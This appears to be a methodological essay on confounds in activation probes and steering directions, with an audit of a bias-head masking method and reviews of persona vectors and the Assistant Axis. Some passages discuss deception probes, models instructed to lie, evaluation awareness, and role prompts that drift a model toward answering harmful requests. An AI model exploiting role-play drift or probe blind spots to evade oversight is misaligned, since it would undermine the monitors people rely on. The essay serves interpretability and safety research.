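How well a token's position can be recovered from activations also depends on the architecture. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), probes on the early layers of a model with absolute position embeddings explained up to 99% of the variance in token position. With rotary embeddings, they explained only 6% to 32%. Those models are encoders, which read text in both directions without a causal mask, so position may be easier to recover from a chat model with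 rotary embeddings than these figures suggest.

### What the last token has read

Recording only the last token avoids averaging over tokens, but that token's activation still depends on everything before it. Each attention head computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, with weights that sum to one, so more text means more competition for the same total weight. Suppose a head gives the start token 100 times as much weight as any other token. The start token's share is then

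$$\frac{100}{100+(T-1)}$$

which is 67% for a prompt of 51 tokens and 25% for one of 301. The head therefore writes a different mixture into the last token's activation even if the additional text is irrelevant to the property under study.

Software that processes several prompts together usually pads the shorter ones to a common length. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that recording activations at a fixed index often captured padding or end-of-text tokens. The study instead located the closing bracket of the answer choice for each model. Without such a step, two prompt sets of different lengths could yield a direction that separates padding from words.

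One way to test the effect of token count is to add filler to the shorter prompts. *Rift* (2026) compares honest prompts with prompts that instruct a model to lie, which are longer because they include a role-play instruction. It measures the rank of the activation matrix, which reflects how many dimensions the activations occupy, rather than a projection. On 20 geographical facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the rank for lies was 1.49 times that for honest prompts. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens to equalise length reduced the ratio to 1.33, but the lie still had the higher rank for all 20 facts.

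*Rift* concludes that the gap reflects deception rather than length. The result shows that token count cannot explain the whole gap, but the padded prompts still lacked a role-play instruction, so the gap could reflect role-play instead of deception. Repeated filler is also unusual text, which may itself affect activations.

### Longer responses contain different sentences

Many studies average over the tokens of a response instead of a prompt. A short response may contain only a verdict, while a longer one adds reasons, examples and caveats. If flattering responses are longer, their mean activation includes more of this material, and the difference from neutral responses partly represents explanation or hedging. Removing the first token does not fix this, because the difference comes from the content of the additional sentences.

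*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found signs of this in probes trained on narrow sets of deceptive and honest examples. These probes appeared to rely on stylistic cues that accompany deception, such as hedging and shorter responses. Probes trained on more varied data could learn features that generalised beyond them.

Instead of plain averaging, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each token in the positive responses with the token in the negative responses that has the most similar activation, then takes the difference between the two activations. This can cancel the effect of the words themselves and leave more of the effect of their context. But every positive token is matched, even if it belongs to a kind of sentence that the negative responses lack, and a longer response still adds more differences to the average.

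### How much remains to be written

Activations also contain information about how much text the model has yet to produce. In *How Much is Left?* (July 2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained two linear probes on three models with seven to eight billion parameters. One probe predicts the total length of the response from the last token of the prompt. The other predicts, at each token of the response, how many tokens remain. Both use the activations of all layers together.

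The table shows the average error, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

| Method | Total length, before the response | Remaining length, during the response |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the median | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Length and wording of the prompt | 50.5 | not applicable |
| Count down from the first probe's prediction | not applicable | 44.0 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 | 36.6 |

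Prompt length and wording account for half of the first probe's improvement over the median. No method could predict total length perfectly from the prompt, because the model samples words at random and its responses to the same prompt vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues estimated this unavoidable error at about 35 tokens. By that estimate, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the median. Across the five natural-language datasets, its error was between 57% and 88% of the median's error.

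In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained probes to identify which tenth of a reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, a token came from. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only 21.2% of the time on traces longer than 16,000 tokens. They warn that the probe may partly detect a token's position and the usual length of a trace.

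Merzouk and colleagues also used their second probe's weights as a steering direction. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the direction reduced the average response to GSM8K questions from 227 tokens to 155, and adding it increased the average to 283. They chose this layer and range of strengths after trying three layers. At layer 8, steering towards longer responses made them shorter. They did not test random directions of the same size or measure whether the answers remained correct. The result shows that moving activations along this direction can change response length, but not that the model normally uses the direction to determine when to stop. *ThinkEdit* (2025) also extracts linear directions that control the length of a model's reasoning.

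These findings matter even when the prompt sets have equal length. If requests for praise lead to longer responses than neutral requests, the activations at the end of the prompt may already encode that difference in expected length. A direction computed from them could predict flattery because flattering responses are long, and steering along it could change both flattery and response length.

### Equal windows and matched lengths

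The simplest correction is to average over the same number of tokens in every text. A window covering tokens 2 to 41 gives each text equal weight at the same positions and leaves out the first token. It excludes texts with fewer than 41 tokens and omits the end of longer ones, where a flattering verdict might appear. A window over the last 40 tokens keeps the ending, but those tokens follow more text in a longer prompt. Neither window removes the effect of expected length, since the opening of a response may already carry information about how much will follow.

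Researchers can instead select prompts so that the two sets have the same distribution of lengths. In Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bands and drew as many chat messages as there were benchmark questions in each band, which gave 1,076 prompts per set.

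The selected messages are unusually long for chats, so the resulting direction may fit ordinary short messages poorly. Character counts are also an imperfect substitute for token counts, because arithmetic and prose divide into tokens differently. Devbunova matched the lengths of only these two groups. The chats rewritten as benchmark questions were slightly longer, and the dialogue lines that served as casual evaluation prompts were shorter. So among the free-text prompts used to train the probe on all four groups, shorter prompts were more likely to be evaluation prompts. This may have helped the probe classify 100% of the dialogue lines as evaluation.

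### Stratifying by length

Stratifying by length keeps more of the data. As with formats, the researcher computes the difference of means within each length band and compares these differences across bands before averaging them. The difference can't be computed in a band that contains prompts from only one set, and it is noisy in a band with few prompts.

The bands need to be narrow for short prompts. In the first-token example, doubling the length from 10 tokens to 20 lowers the average from 50.9 to 26.0, while doubling it from 200 to 400 lowers it only from 3.5 to 2.2.

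### Regressing length out

Regression uses all the prompts. The researcher fits each coordinate of the activation as a straight-line function of length $L$,

$$h(x)=a+c\,L(x)+e(x)$$

and then computes the difference of means from the residuals $e(x)$. *Family lexicon*, a brain-imaging study, handles the length of people's and places' names in this way. It fits the line on the training data alone and subtracts the prediction from both the training and the test data, so that the test data do not influence the correction.

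This fails when length and label nearly coincide. If every prompt in $A$ has 60 tokens and every prompt in $B$ has 20, the line passes through both means and the residuals contain no difference at all. More generally, suppose the property contributes $\delta$ to the activation, length has a linear effect, and the correlation between length and the label is $\rho$. The difference between the average residuals is then

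$$(1-\rho^2)\,\delta$$

When length and label have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the property's contribution remains. The direction is still right on average, but the noise relative to the signal is about 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. Offsetting this takes about five times as many prompts. Including the label in the regression restores the size of the difference but gives exactly the same direction on the same prompts, so it does not reduce the relative noise.

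Linear regression on length can also miss the effect it is meant to remove. In the example where every prompt in $A$ has 30 tokens and the prompts in $B$ have 10 or 50, the sets have the same average length, so regression on length leaves the gap of 13.3 unchanged. Regression on $1/T$ would remove the gap completely, but it would not remove effects of a different shape, such as the gradual dilution of attention.

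A correction fitted to one kind of text may not work on another. On Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues' remaining-length probe had an average error of 38.8 tokens when they trained and tested it on GSM8K. A probe trained on long reasoning problems had an average error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, worse than always predicting GSM8K's median. Ruscio and colleagues found that removing the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B reduced the effect of position on attention scores by only 3%, so position is probably spread over many directions.

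### When the bias changes the length

Prompt length is fixed before the model responds, so the model's bias cannot have caused it. Balancing prompt length between prompt sets is therefore safe in principle, although the property may be hard to express in a shorter prompt. Response length, however, may be part of the bias. A flattering response can be longer because it contains more praise, and a prejudiced response can be shorter because the model offers less help to some people.

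Suppose flattery shifts a response's projection by 1 directly and also makes the response 40 tokens longer, with each additional token adding 0.05. The total shift is 3, and an accurate correction for length reduces it to 1. The total is the relevant figure for comparing flattering and neutral responses. It would mislead a monitor, because an unbiased response that was 40 tokens longer for another reason would still shift by 2. Reporting the projection with and without the correction shows how much of the shift depends on length.

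Length can be a useful signal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false answers) in two models on three sets of factual questions. Simple statistics of answer length often matched or outperformed more elaborate detectors. Removing length from such a detector could therefore make it less accurate, but if a detector is no better than a token count, there is little reason to think it measures an internal marker of falsehood.

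Matching response lengths after the fact also selects unusual cases. If flattering responses are normally long, the matched sample contains the shortest of them and the longest neutral ones, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Asking for responses of about 100 words in both prompt sets avoids this selection, but a study of how the bias affects responses of unrestricted length also needs responses without the limit.

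## What did a mean reference vector measure in studies of social bias?

A dispute over one method for reducing social bias shows how format and length can affect a published result. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, introduced DiffHeads, which looks for the attention heads that produce unfair answers and switches them off. They report that it reduced unfairness by 49.4% when models answered directly and by 40.3% when models reasoned first. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tried to reproduce the method on the same two models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and did not find the reduction. Alam argues that the method's central score cannot distinguish bias from other features of the answers.

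### Scoring attention heads against a mean

Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, each add a vector to the residual stream. Qwen has 28 layers of 28 heads, and Llama has 32 layers of 32 heads. DiffHeads is meant to find the few heads that contribute most to unfair answers.

Each of the 2,516 questions asks the model to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Han and colleagues ask each question twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with "Let's think step by step" added. A second model judges each answer as fair or unfair. Across eight models, the average unfairness rate was 51.8% for direct answers and 9.4% for step-by-step answers. Han and colleagues suspected that some heads are active mainly when the model answers directly.

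To find them, they score every head separately on the fair and the unfair answers. Let $o_h(r)$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at response token $r$, let $R$ be the set of response tokens, and let $\bar v$ be a reference vector averaged over response tokens. The score is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\big[\,o_h(r)\cdot\bar v\,\big]_+^2$$

The brackets with the plus sign replace negative values with zero. If a head's dot products with the reference at three tokens are 3, −2 and 1, its score is $(9+0+1)/3\approx 3.3$. Han and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer and rank the heads. They then mask the heads that rank in the top $k$ for unfair answers but not for fair ones, setting their output to zero.

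The reference is similar to a mean activation over a prompt set, but it averages over the tokens of a response. Because it is a raw mean with no control set subtracted, it probably contains a large part of the shared offset. Squaring then gives more weight to heads that constantly write along this offset. Suppose one head usually contributes 5 along the reference but contributes 6 in unfair answers, while another goes from 0 to 1. Both contributions increase by 1, but the first head's score rises by 11 and the second's by 1.

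Selecting by rank also ignores the size of the difference. With $k=20$, DiffHeads would mask a head that ranks 20th for unfair answers and 21st for fair ones, but not one that ranks first for unfair answers and 20th for fair ones.

The table shows the percentage of direct answers that the judge labeled unfair. In the two-turn version, the user names the groups in a second message.

| Model and setting | No masking | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
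|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama, two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen, one turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

The average fell from 55.1% to 27.9%, which is the reported reduction of 49.4%. Masking also lowered Llama's accuracy from 86.3% to 82.1% on arithmetic problems and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge. Qwen lost about two points on each.

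### What the judge counts as unfair

The judge's instructions define a fair answer as one that refuses to choose between the groups or gives a fair explanation. One of Han and colleagues' examples of an unfair answer is that, according to research, women are more likely to take on caregiving roles. This may be accurate, but the judge marked it as unfair because it favoured one of the two groups.

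The label therefore mostly separates answers in which the model picks a group from answers in which it declines to, and doesn't record which group it picked. A model that picked a group at random, or always picked the one named first, would have an unfairness rate near 100% without any systematic bias about the groups themselves. Many of the unfair answers may well reflect stereotypes, but we can't tell how many from the rate alone.

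The unfairness rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Alam used prompts that give the model a role to play. On 61 questions about protected groups, Qwen's unfairness rate for direct answers was 96.7% with the role and 18.0% without it. Only five of another 60 responses collected without the role were unfair, too few for a useful comparison. The method needs a provocative prompt to produce enough unfair answers to average.

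### The head scores and response length

Alam first confirmed that the behaviour replicates. With the role-play prompt and 60 questions in each style, Qwen's unfairness rate was 80.0% for direct answers and 22.5% for step-by-step answers. Llama's rates were 77.8% and 16.7%.

Alam then tested whether answer length could explain the head scores. Subtracting each head's score on fair answers from its score on unfair ones gave a "fairness map" with one value per head. A second map compared answers longer than the median with shorter ones, regardless of their fairness labels. The correlation between the two maps was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of the ten heads with the highest values in Qwen's fairness map were also among the ten whose scores fell most in longer answers.

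Qwen's unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and its fair ones 104.8. Naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal to name one. Length can affect an average over response tokens in several ways, as the previous section explained, so this difference looks like strong evidence that DiffHeads selects heads for their response to length.

Further checks seemed to support this result. Limiting every score to the first 12 tokens hardly changed the correlation, once Alam accounted for the answers this check excluded. When Alam used only direct answers and a milder role, the correlation in Qwen was −0.970, and the top ten heads were also the ten most suppressed by length.

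But these checks are weak when fairness and length overlap. If nearly all unfair answers are short and nearly all fair ones are long, dividing the answers by either property produces almost the same two groups, and the two maps will resemble each other, with the sign reversed, whichever property the heads respond to. In the sample with the milder role, a randomly chosen fair answer was longer than a randomly chosen unfair one about 96% of the time. Alam calls this overlap and the high correlation between the maps "one fact measured twice".

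### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

To separate length from fairness, Alam added two prompts to get long unfair answers and short fair ones. A verbose prompt asked Qwen to state its choice and explain it in detail, and a terse prompt asked for one short sentence. Together with the two original styles, this gave 240 answers to the same 60 questions, and 220 of those answers could be labelled. Alam kept the ten heads selected earlier.

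Over all the answers together, the correlation between the heads' score and length was −0.758. Within each prompt, the results were quite different.

| Prompt | Answers | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Verbose | 60 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| Terse | 60 | −0.03 | 0.73 |

A pooled correlation mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a terse prompt gets answers of 10 and 20 tokens that score 8 and 9, and a verbose prompt gets answers of 100 and 110 tokens that score 2 and 3. The longer answer scores higher under each prompt, but the correlation over all four answers is −0.96. It is negative because the terse prompt happens to produce both shorter answers and higher scores, so it doesn't show that length lowers scores.

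In the terse condition, length explained 1% of the variance in the score. Answers there averaged only 10 tokens, but their lengths still varied widely relative to that average, with a standard deviation of 5.6 tokens, and the score still varied with the label. The change of sign between prompts is stronger evidence that the score does not simply fall with length, because such a score would do so under every prompt. The result also went against Alam's prediction that the heads would track length and show almost no correlation with the label.

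The prompt alone explained 64% of the variance in the score across all answers, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. After Alam adjusted for other factors, the prompts' effects on the score did not rise or fall steadily with answer length. The terse and step-by-step prompts, whose answers averaged about 10 and 384 tokens, both had positive effects, while the verbose prompt, whose answers averaged about 165 tokens, had a negative effect.

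The fair and unfair sets in DiffHeads contain different mixtures of prompt styles. In Alam's data for Qwen, the direct prompt produced 48 of the 57 unfair answers (84%) but only 12 of the 43 fair ones (28%). Every question appears in both styles, so Han and colleagues argue that the sets match in content, but sorting the answers by label breaks that match. Any effect of prompt style on a head therefore enters the comparison, just as the effect of a multiple-choice layout would if that layout were much more common in one set.

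Alam slightly overstates the result in concluding that the score tracks the identity of the prompt. Prompt identity explains 64% of the variance, and adding length and the label raises this to 78%, so these two account for about two fifths of what prompt identity leaves unexplained. The score also correlated positively with the label under all four prompts. Some correlation was expected for the two original styles, because Alam had selected the heads using those same answers. The correlation under the two new prompts is more informative, although the questions were the same.

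It is also unclear which property of the prompts matters, because their wording, the position of the instruction and the format of the answer all changed together. A better comparison would select heads from fair and unfair answers to a single prompt. When Alam computed separate maps for direct and step-by-step answers in Qwen, the estimated correlation between the two maps was only 0.29 to 0.49. This estimate is very imprecise because it relies on nine unfair step-by-step answers.

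### The fairness label and the name of a group

The correlation with the label might suggest that the heads respond to bias after all. The difficulty is that nearly every unfair answer names a group and, under the terse prompt, nearly every fair answer does not:

| Terse answers | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The label and the presence of a group's name are both yes-or-no properties, and the correlation between them, called φ (phi), is 0.95. The heads' score had a correlation of 0.69 with the label and 0.67 with the presence of a group's name. These figures were calculated separately from those in the earlier table. Only one of the 60 answers could help distinguish a head that responds to bias from one that responds to words such as "women", so a larger sample of the same kind would help very little.

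Part of this overlap comes from Alam's labelling rule, which labels an answer unfair if its first 250 characters name a group and the model commits to that group. An answer such as "the second one" chooses a group without naming it, so the rule would not label it unfair. DiffHeads used a language model as its judge, which could label such an answer correctly. Still, the natural way to answer a question about men and women is to name one of them, so the original data probably have much the same problem.

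Comparing a head's scores on two kinds of answer would separate the explanations. One kind is a refusal that names both groups, such as a statement that neither men nor women are more trustworthy. The other is a choice that identifies a group only by position. A head that scores high on the first and low on the second probably responds to the names. The verbose prompt may have produced some refusals that name both groups, but Alam measured the overlap only for the terse prompt.

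### A reference built from the scored tokens

DiffHeads builds its reference by averaging activations over response tokens, then scores the heads on the same response. The heads contributed to those activations, so each head is partly compared with itself.

To see the effect, suppose a head adds the same vector $o_h$ at every token and everything else in the model adds $u$. If the reference comes from the residual stream at or after the head's layer, its direction before scaling is $o_h+u$, and the head's dot product with it is

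$$o_h\cdot(o_h+u)=\lVert o_h\rVert^2+o_h\cdot u$$

The first term is positive whatever the head does. Suppose $u$ has length 10 and is perpendicular to $o_h$, so that the head's output has no component along the rest of the model's output. After scaling the reference to length one, a head with output of length 2 scores $16/104\approx 0.15$, and one with output of length 4 scores $256/116\approx 2.2$, about 14 times as high. A head can therefore rank near the top because its output is large. If its output happens to be larger in direct answers, it can look like a bias head for that reason alone.

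Building the reference from other responses would solve only part of the problem, because the same head also contributed to those responses. A researcher would also have to subtract the head's output from the reference before scoring the head.

Alam identifies another circularity in the labels. DiffHeads uses the judge's verdicts to choose the heads, then uses the same kind of verdict to measure whether masking them worked. Testing on new questions guards against chance patterns in the first set, but not against a flaw in the definition of fairness. A method that made the model refuse more often would succeed by this measure even if its remaining answers were just as prejudiced. Alam credits Yang and colleagues, who studied biased attention heads in 2023, with avoiding this problem by using a second, independent measure of bias for evaluation.

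### Broken answers counted as fair

Masking heads can damage a model's language. The model might write "People from the the north" or repeat itself until the answer is meaningless. Such an answer makes no clear choice between groups, so a careless evaluator counts it as an improvement.

In one of Alam's tests on Qwen, 98 of 100 answers were unfair before masking. After Alam masked a random set of heads, 80 were unfair, 2 were fair and 18 could not be classified. Of the 82 classifiable answers, 97.6% were unfair, almost no change. Dividing by all 100 answers instead gives a fall from 98% to 80%, a mistake Alam reports having made in an earlier version of the analysis.

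Even when unclassifiable answers are left out, the unfairness rate can mislead, because the remaining answers may not be typical. When Alam masked one version of the DiffHeads selection in Llama, 25 of 80 answers could not be classified. Among the other 55, the unfairness rate was 58.2%, compared with 70.8% before masking. No other version of the selection lowered the rate, and Alam excluded this result because so much of the output was broken. A fair report would give the number of unclassifiable answers next to the rate and treat a fall as doubtful when that number is high.

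Unfairness rose with the other three versions, by 1.3 and 11.1 percentage points in Qwen and by 8.6 points in Llama, though only the 11.1-point rise was statistically significant. Random sets of heads from the same layers gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100% in Qwen and from 60% to 89% in Llama, even after Alam excluded the sets that broke the output. Comparing the method with a single random set is therefore nearly useless, because the choice of set could make the same method look excellent or harmful.

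The evidence does not establish that DiffHeads' published reductions also came from broken answers. Llama's losses on the knowledge and arithmetic tests suggest some damage, but when Han and colleagues masked random heads, Llama's unfairness rate rose. The most direct test would be to check the original answers for repetition and incoherence.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Alam's study is small. It used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, and another 80 to test masking. Both models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, which might change the behaviour of individual heads. The four-prompt experiment covers only Qwen. Alam, the sole author, did all the human labelling used to check the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels agreed on 87% of a sample of 120 answers.

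Some evidence suggests that sample size is not the main reason for the failure to replicate. Maps from two halves of the data agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.95. Alam ran a positive control, a related test that should produce an effect if the set-up works, and found a consistent change in both models. Han and colleagues reported a fall of 29 points for Llama's one-turn direct answers, and 80 questions should be enough to detect a change that large. These checks show that the audit can detect some effects, but not that it masked the same heads as the original study.

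That uncertainty is considerable, because the original description leaves several choices open. It does not state $k$, and its formula for choosing heads conflicts with its figure. It refers to the "first few tokens" of the response in one place and to an average over all response tokens in another. It also doesn't say which layer the reference comes from. Alam tried both the final layer and the layer of the head being scored. In Qwen, the two selections shared only 2 of 10 heads, although the answers and labels were the same.

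The audit therefore gives stronger evidence about what can be concluded from the score than about whether DiffHeads works. Even if another interpretation of the method reproduced the full reduction, the unfair set would still contain more direct answers, and its answers would still tend to name a group. The reduction would be a real effect on the judge's verdicts, but its cause would be uncertain.

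### Groups known in advance

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by choosing which inputs to compare before the model produces anything, for example two texts that differ only in the word for a group (a minimal pair). *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) ranks heads by their sensitivity to fairness tests and removes a few directions from the selected heads' outputs. This preserved the model's language better than masking whole heads. In a pilot with four models, it reduced the gap on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, in all four.

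Alam classes this as a minimal-pair method, so differences in response length do not arise. But if only the group word changes, the label depends entirely on which group word is present. A head that distinguishes "he" from "she" will therefore respond differently to the two prompts in a pair, whether or not it contributes to a stereotype.

Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, instead compare known groups within a class. They study classifiers for images and short texts, not chat models. In a collection of photographs of faces, most of the people with blond hair are women, and a classifier trained on it may use gender as a shortcut. They average the activations for blond women and for blond men and subtract:

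$$d=\mu_{\text{blond, women}}-\mu_{\text{blond, men}}$$

Both averages contain blond hair, so its effect cancels to the extent that it is the same for both groups. They then remove each activation's component along the reference direction $r$:

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

One version removes the most effective direction, chosen on separate data, at every layer. The other removes a different direction at each layer. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, and its ranges cover the results for directions computed from two different classes.

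| Image dataset | No correction | One direction | A direction per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type, biased by background) | 62.5% | 75.9–76.5% | 78.2–84.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour, biased by gender) | 47.8% | 64.8% | 62.2% |
| UTKFace (gender, biased by age) | 74.3% | 76.5–79.7% | 47.1–51.0% |

The improvements are evidence that the classifiers relied on something along these directions. Because the outcome is accuracy against the dataset's labels, a broken classifier would score poorly rather than appear fair. On CelebA, however, accuracy for the worst group remained far below the 88.9% that a retraining method reached. The paper also tests a text dataset, but the uncorrected results it lists are identical to those for CelebA. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the improvement on the text dataset is uncertain.

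Even when the groups are known, the difference $d$ may include more than group membership. Blond men and blond women may also differ in age, hair length, make-up or the background of their photographs, and all of these enter $d$. The Waterbirds results may reflect such complications. If a background added the same vector to every photograph, the directions from landbirds and waterbirds would be the same apart from their sign, and removing either would give the same accuracy. With a direction per layer, the accuracies were 84.0% and 78.2%. This gap could come from sampling noise or from a background that affects the two kinds of bird differently.

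On UTKFace, removing a direction at every layer lowered the worst group's accuracy by more than 23 points. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the features that reveal a person's age may overlap with those the classifier needs to recognise gender.

### Rules known in advance

Some biases, such as a model's preference for answers in a certain position, follow a rule that a researcher can write down. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* to target that preference with an early method called SteerFair. They tested it on three models that answer questions about images.

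For a yes-or-no question, the possible rules are "always choose the first option" and "always choose the last". The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders and append the answer that follows the rule:

| Order of options | Answer under "first" rule | Answer under "last" rule |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no | yes | no |
| no, yes | no | yes |

Each set contains the same questions, the same two orders and the same number of yeses and noes. Subtracting one set's mean from the other's would cancel these and leave only the effect of the answer's position. Nobody has to judge the answers or know which ones are correct.

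For each rule and attention head, SteerFair uses the first principal component of one set's activations rather than that difference. This calculation usually starts by subtracting the set's average. If SteerFair does this, it removes the rule, which all the examples share, and the remaining variation could partly reflect whether the answer was yes or no. The directions for the two rules were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that they contain more than a shared yes-or-no difference. Their exact content remains unclear, and the main evidence for them is the effect of subtracting them.

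Adila and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with the order of the options. For LLaVA, on questions about whether a caption matches an image, the standard deviation fell from 12.6 to 5.4 percentage points and average accuracy stayed at about 71%. For InstructBLIP, on the same task, the standard deviation fell from 24.2 points to 0.6, but average accuracy was 50.3%. Half of the captions are correct, so a model that answered yes to everything would score 50% in both orders, with no variation. The fall in InstructBLIP's variation is therefore not enough to show that the method worked.

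The directions transferred unevenly between datasets. LLaVA did better on the caption questions with a direction from another dataset than with one from the captions. InstructBLIP's score on that other dataset fell from 1,176 to 844 when it used the direction from the captions, and the variation between orders more than tripled. InstructBLIP's result does not support Adila and colleagues' conclusion that the directions generalise.

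They also acknowledge that the method works only for biases that can be listed. Prejudice rarely follows a simple rule. It may show up in which qualities a model mentions or how much help it offers, and a list of rules would miss the forms that nobody thought of. Even when a rule fully describes the bias, the researcher supplies the biased answers, so a model that never chooses answers by their position could still yield a direction for position bias.

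For questions that compare two groups, a researcher can measure the model's choice without a judge by using the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of answers, as Alam suggests. Suppose the log odds of "men" over "women" are 1.5 when the question names men first and −0.5 when it names women first. The average, 0.5, measures the model's lean towards men, and half the difference, 1.0, measures its preference for whichever group is named first. The model's most likely answer is the first group in both cases, and DiffHeads' judge would label both answers unfair without distinguishing the two effects. A researcher can compare each question's average with the question's projection onto a reference direction. The average leaves out refusals, so a model that would decline to answer would still receive a score.

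## Does a shift along the direction show that a model's tendency has changed?

Researchers also use reference directions to track change. To test whether a new instruction, a long conversation or further training has made a model more sycophantic, they may compare its average projection onto the direction before and after. A higher average shows that the activations moved along the direction, but whether it also shows a change in the model's tendency depends on what else differed between the two measurements.

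### Three kinds of shift

The simplest comparison uses one model and two prompt sets. Its shift along the reference direction $r$ is

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot r$$

Researchers have to keep the model, layer, token position and template the same, and the prompts should differ only in the feature whose effect they want to measure. *Neural Transparency* (2025) takes the activation at the last token of a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and projects it onto directions for personality traits. The projections are used to forecast the chatbot's behavior before it replies. But a system prompt that asks for flattery also contains words about flattery, and these could raise the projection even if the model ignored the instruction.

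For a shift during a conversation, let $c_t$ be the text of the first $t$ turns and $Q$ a set of test questions. The shift since the start is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big[h(c_t,q)-h(c_0,q)\big]\cdot r$$

where $c_0$ is an empty conversation. The model and the test questions stay fixed, and only the preceding text changes. Some studies project the model's own reply at each turn instead, so the text they measure changes too.

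For a shift between versions of a model, the researcher runs the same $n$ texts through both:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)\big]\cdot r$$

The texts, template, layer, token position and direction all have to be the same for both versions.

Only training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns. They stay the same during a conversation, and the next conversation starts afresh. A shift along the direction within a conversation can therefore show at most that the context has changed what the model is likely to do next.

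### Persona vectors

The best-known directions for tracking traits come from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Later papers describe and reuse the method. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed this approach to build a persona vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They had a language model write 50 moral dilemmas and posed each one to Qwen ten times, each time after a different prefix. Five prefixes encouraged altruism and five discouraged it. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each of the 500 responses. A second model rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept a pair only if the encouraged response scored at least 50 and the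 discouraged one scored below 50. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the encouraged and discouraged responses in the remaining pairs. The filter ensures that the labels describe what the model wrote and not just what the prefix requested, but it does not remove other differences between the responses, such as tone or length.

Sun and Zhang then tested the vector on six economic games. In one of them, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Prefixes that encouraged altruism raised both the altruism ratings and the projections, and the model gave more away. The vector therefore carried over from moral dilemmas to decisions about money. However, responses with selfish prefixes had about the same ratings and projections as responses with no prefix, so the vector may not measure selfishness. The same model rated the responses used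 to build the vector and those used to test it, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge could make the evidence circular.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing that persona vectors can also detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. If projections rise in the models whose behaviour changes and stay the same in the others, that is good evidence that a shift reflects a changed tendency. The evidence is even stronger if the projection is measured on one text and predicts behaviour in another.

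### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues provide a test of this stronger kind. They study how far a chat model has moved from its default character, the helpful assistant, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and used five system prompts per role and 240 questions to produce 1,200 responses for each role. A judge model separated responses that were fully in character from those that were only partly so or not at all. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a vector for each role with at least ten suitable responses.

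Lu and colleagues also collected 1,200 responses to the same questions with ordinary system prompts or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$a=\mu_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the vector for role $k$ and $K$ is the number of roles that the model played fully. Besides distance from the Assistant, the axis may reflect other things that the roles have in common, such as a more theatrical style and the effect of an instruction to play a part.

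To link the axis to behaviour, they combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions and recorded the model's 2,750 replies. They then continued each conversation with one of 440 harmful requests at a time. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models very rarely gave harmful answers when their first reply was near the Assistant end.

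The first reply had nothing to do with the harmful request, so its projection could not simply reflect the words of a harmful answer. The result is therefore good evidence that a projection can help predict what a model will do next. But correlations of this size leave 73% to 85% of the variation in harmful answers unexplained. For example, angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant character makes harmful traits possible without determining which traits appear.

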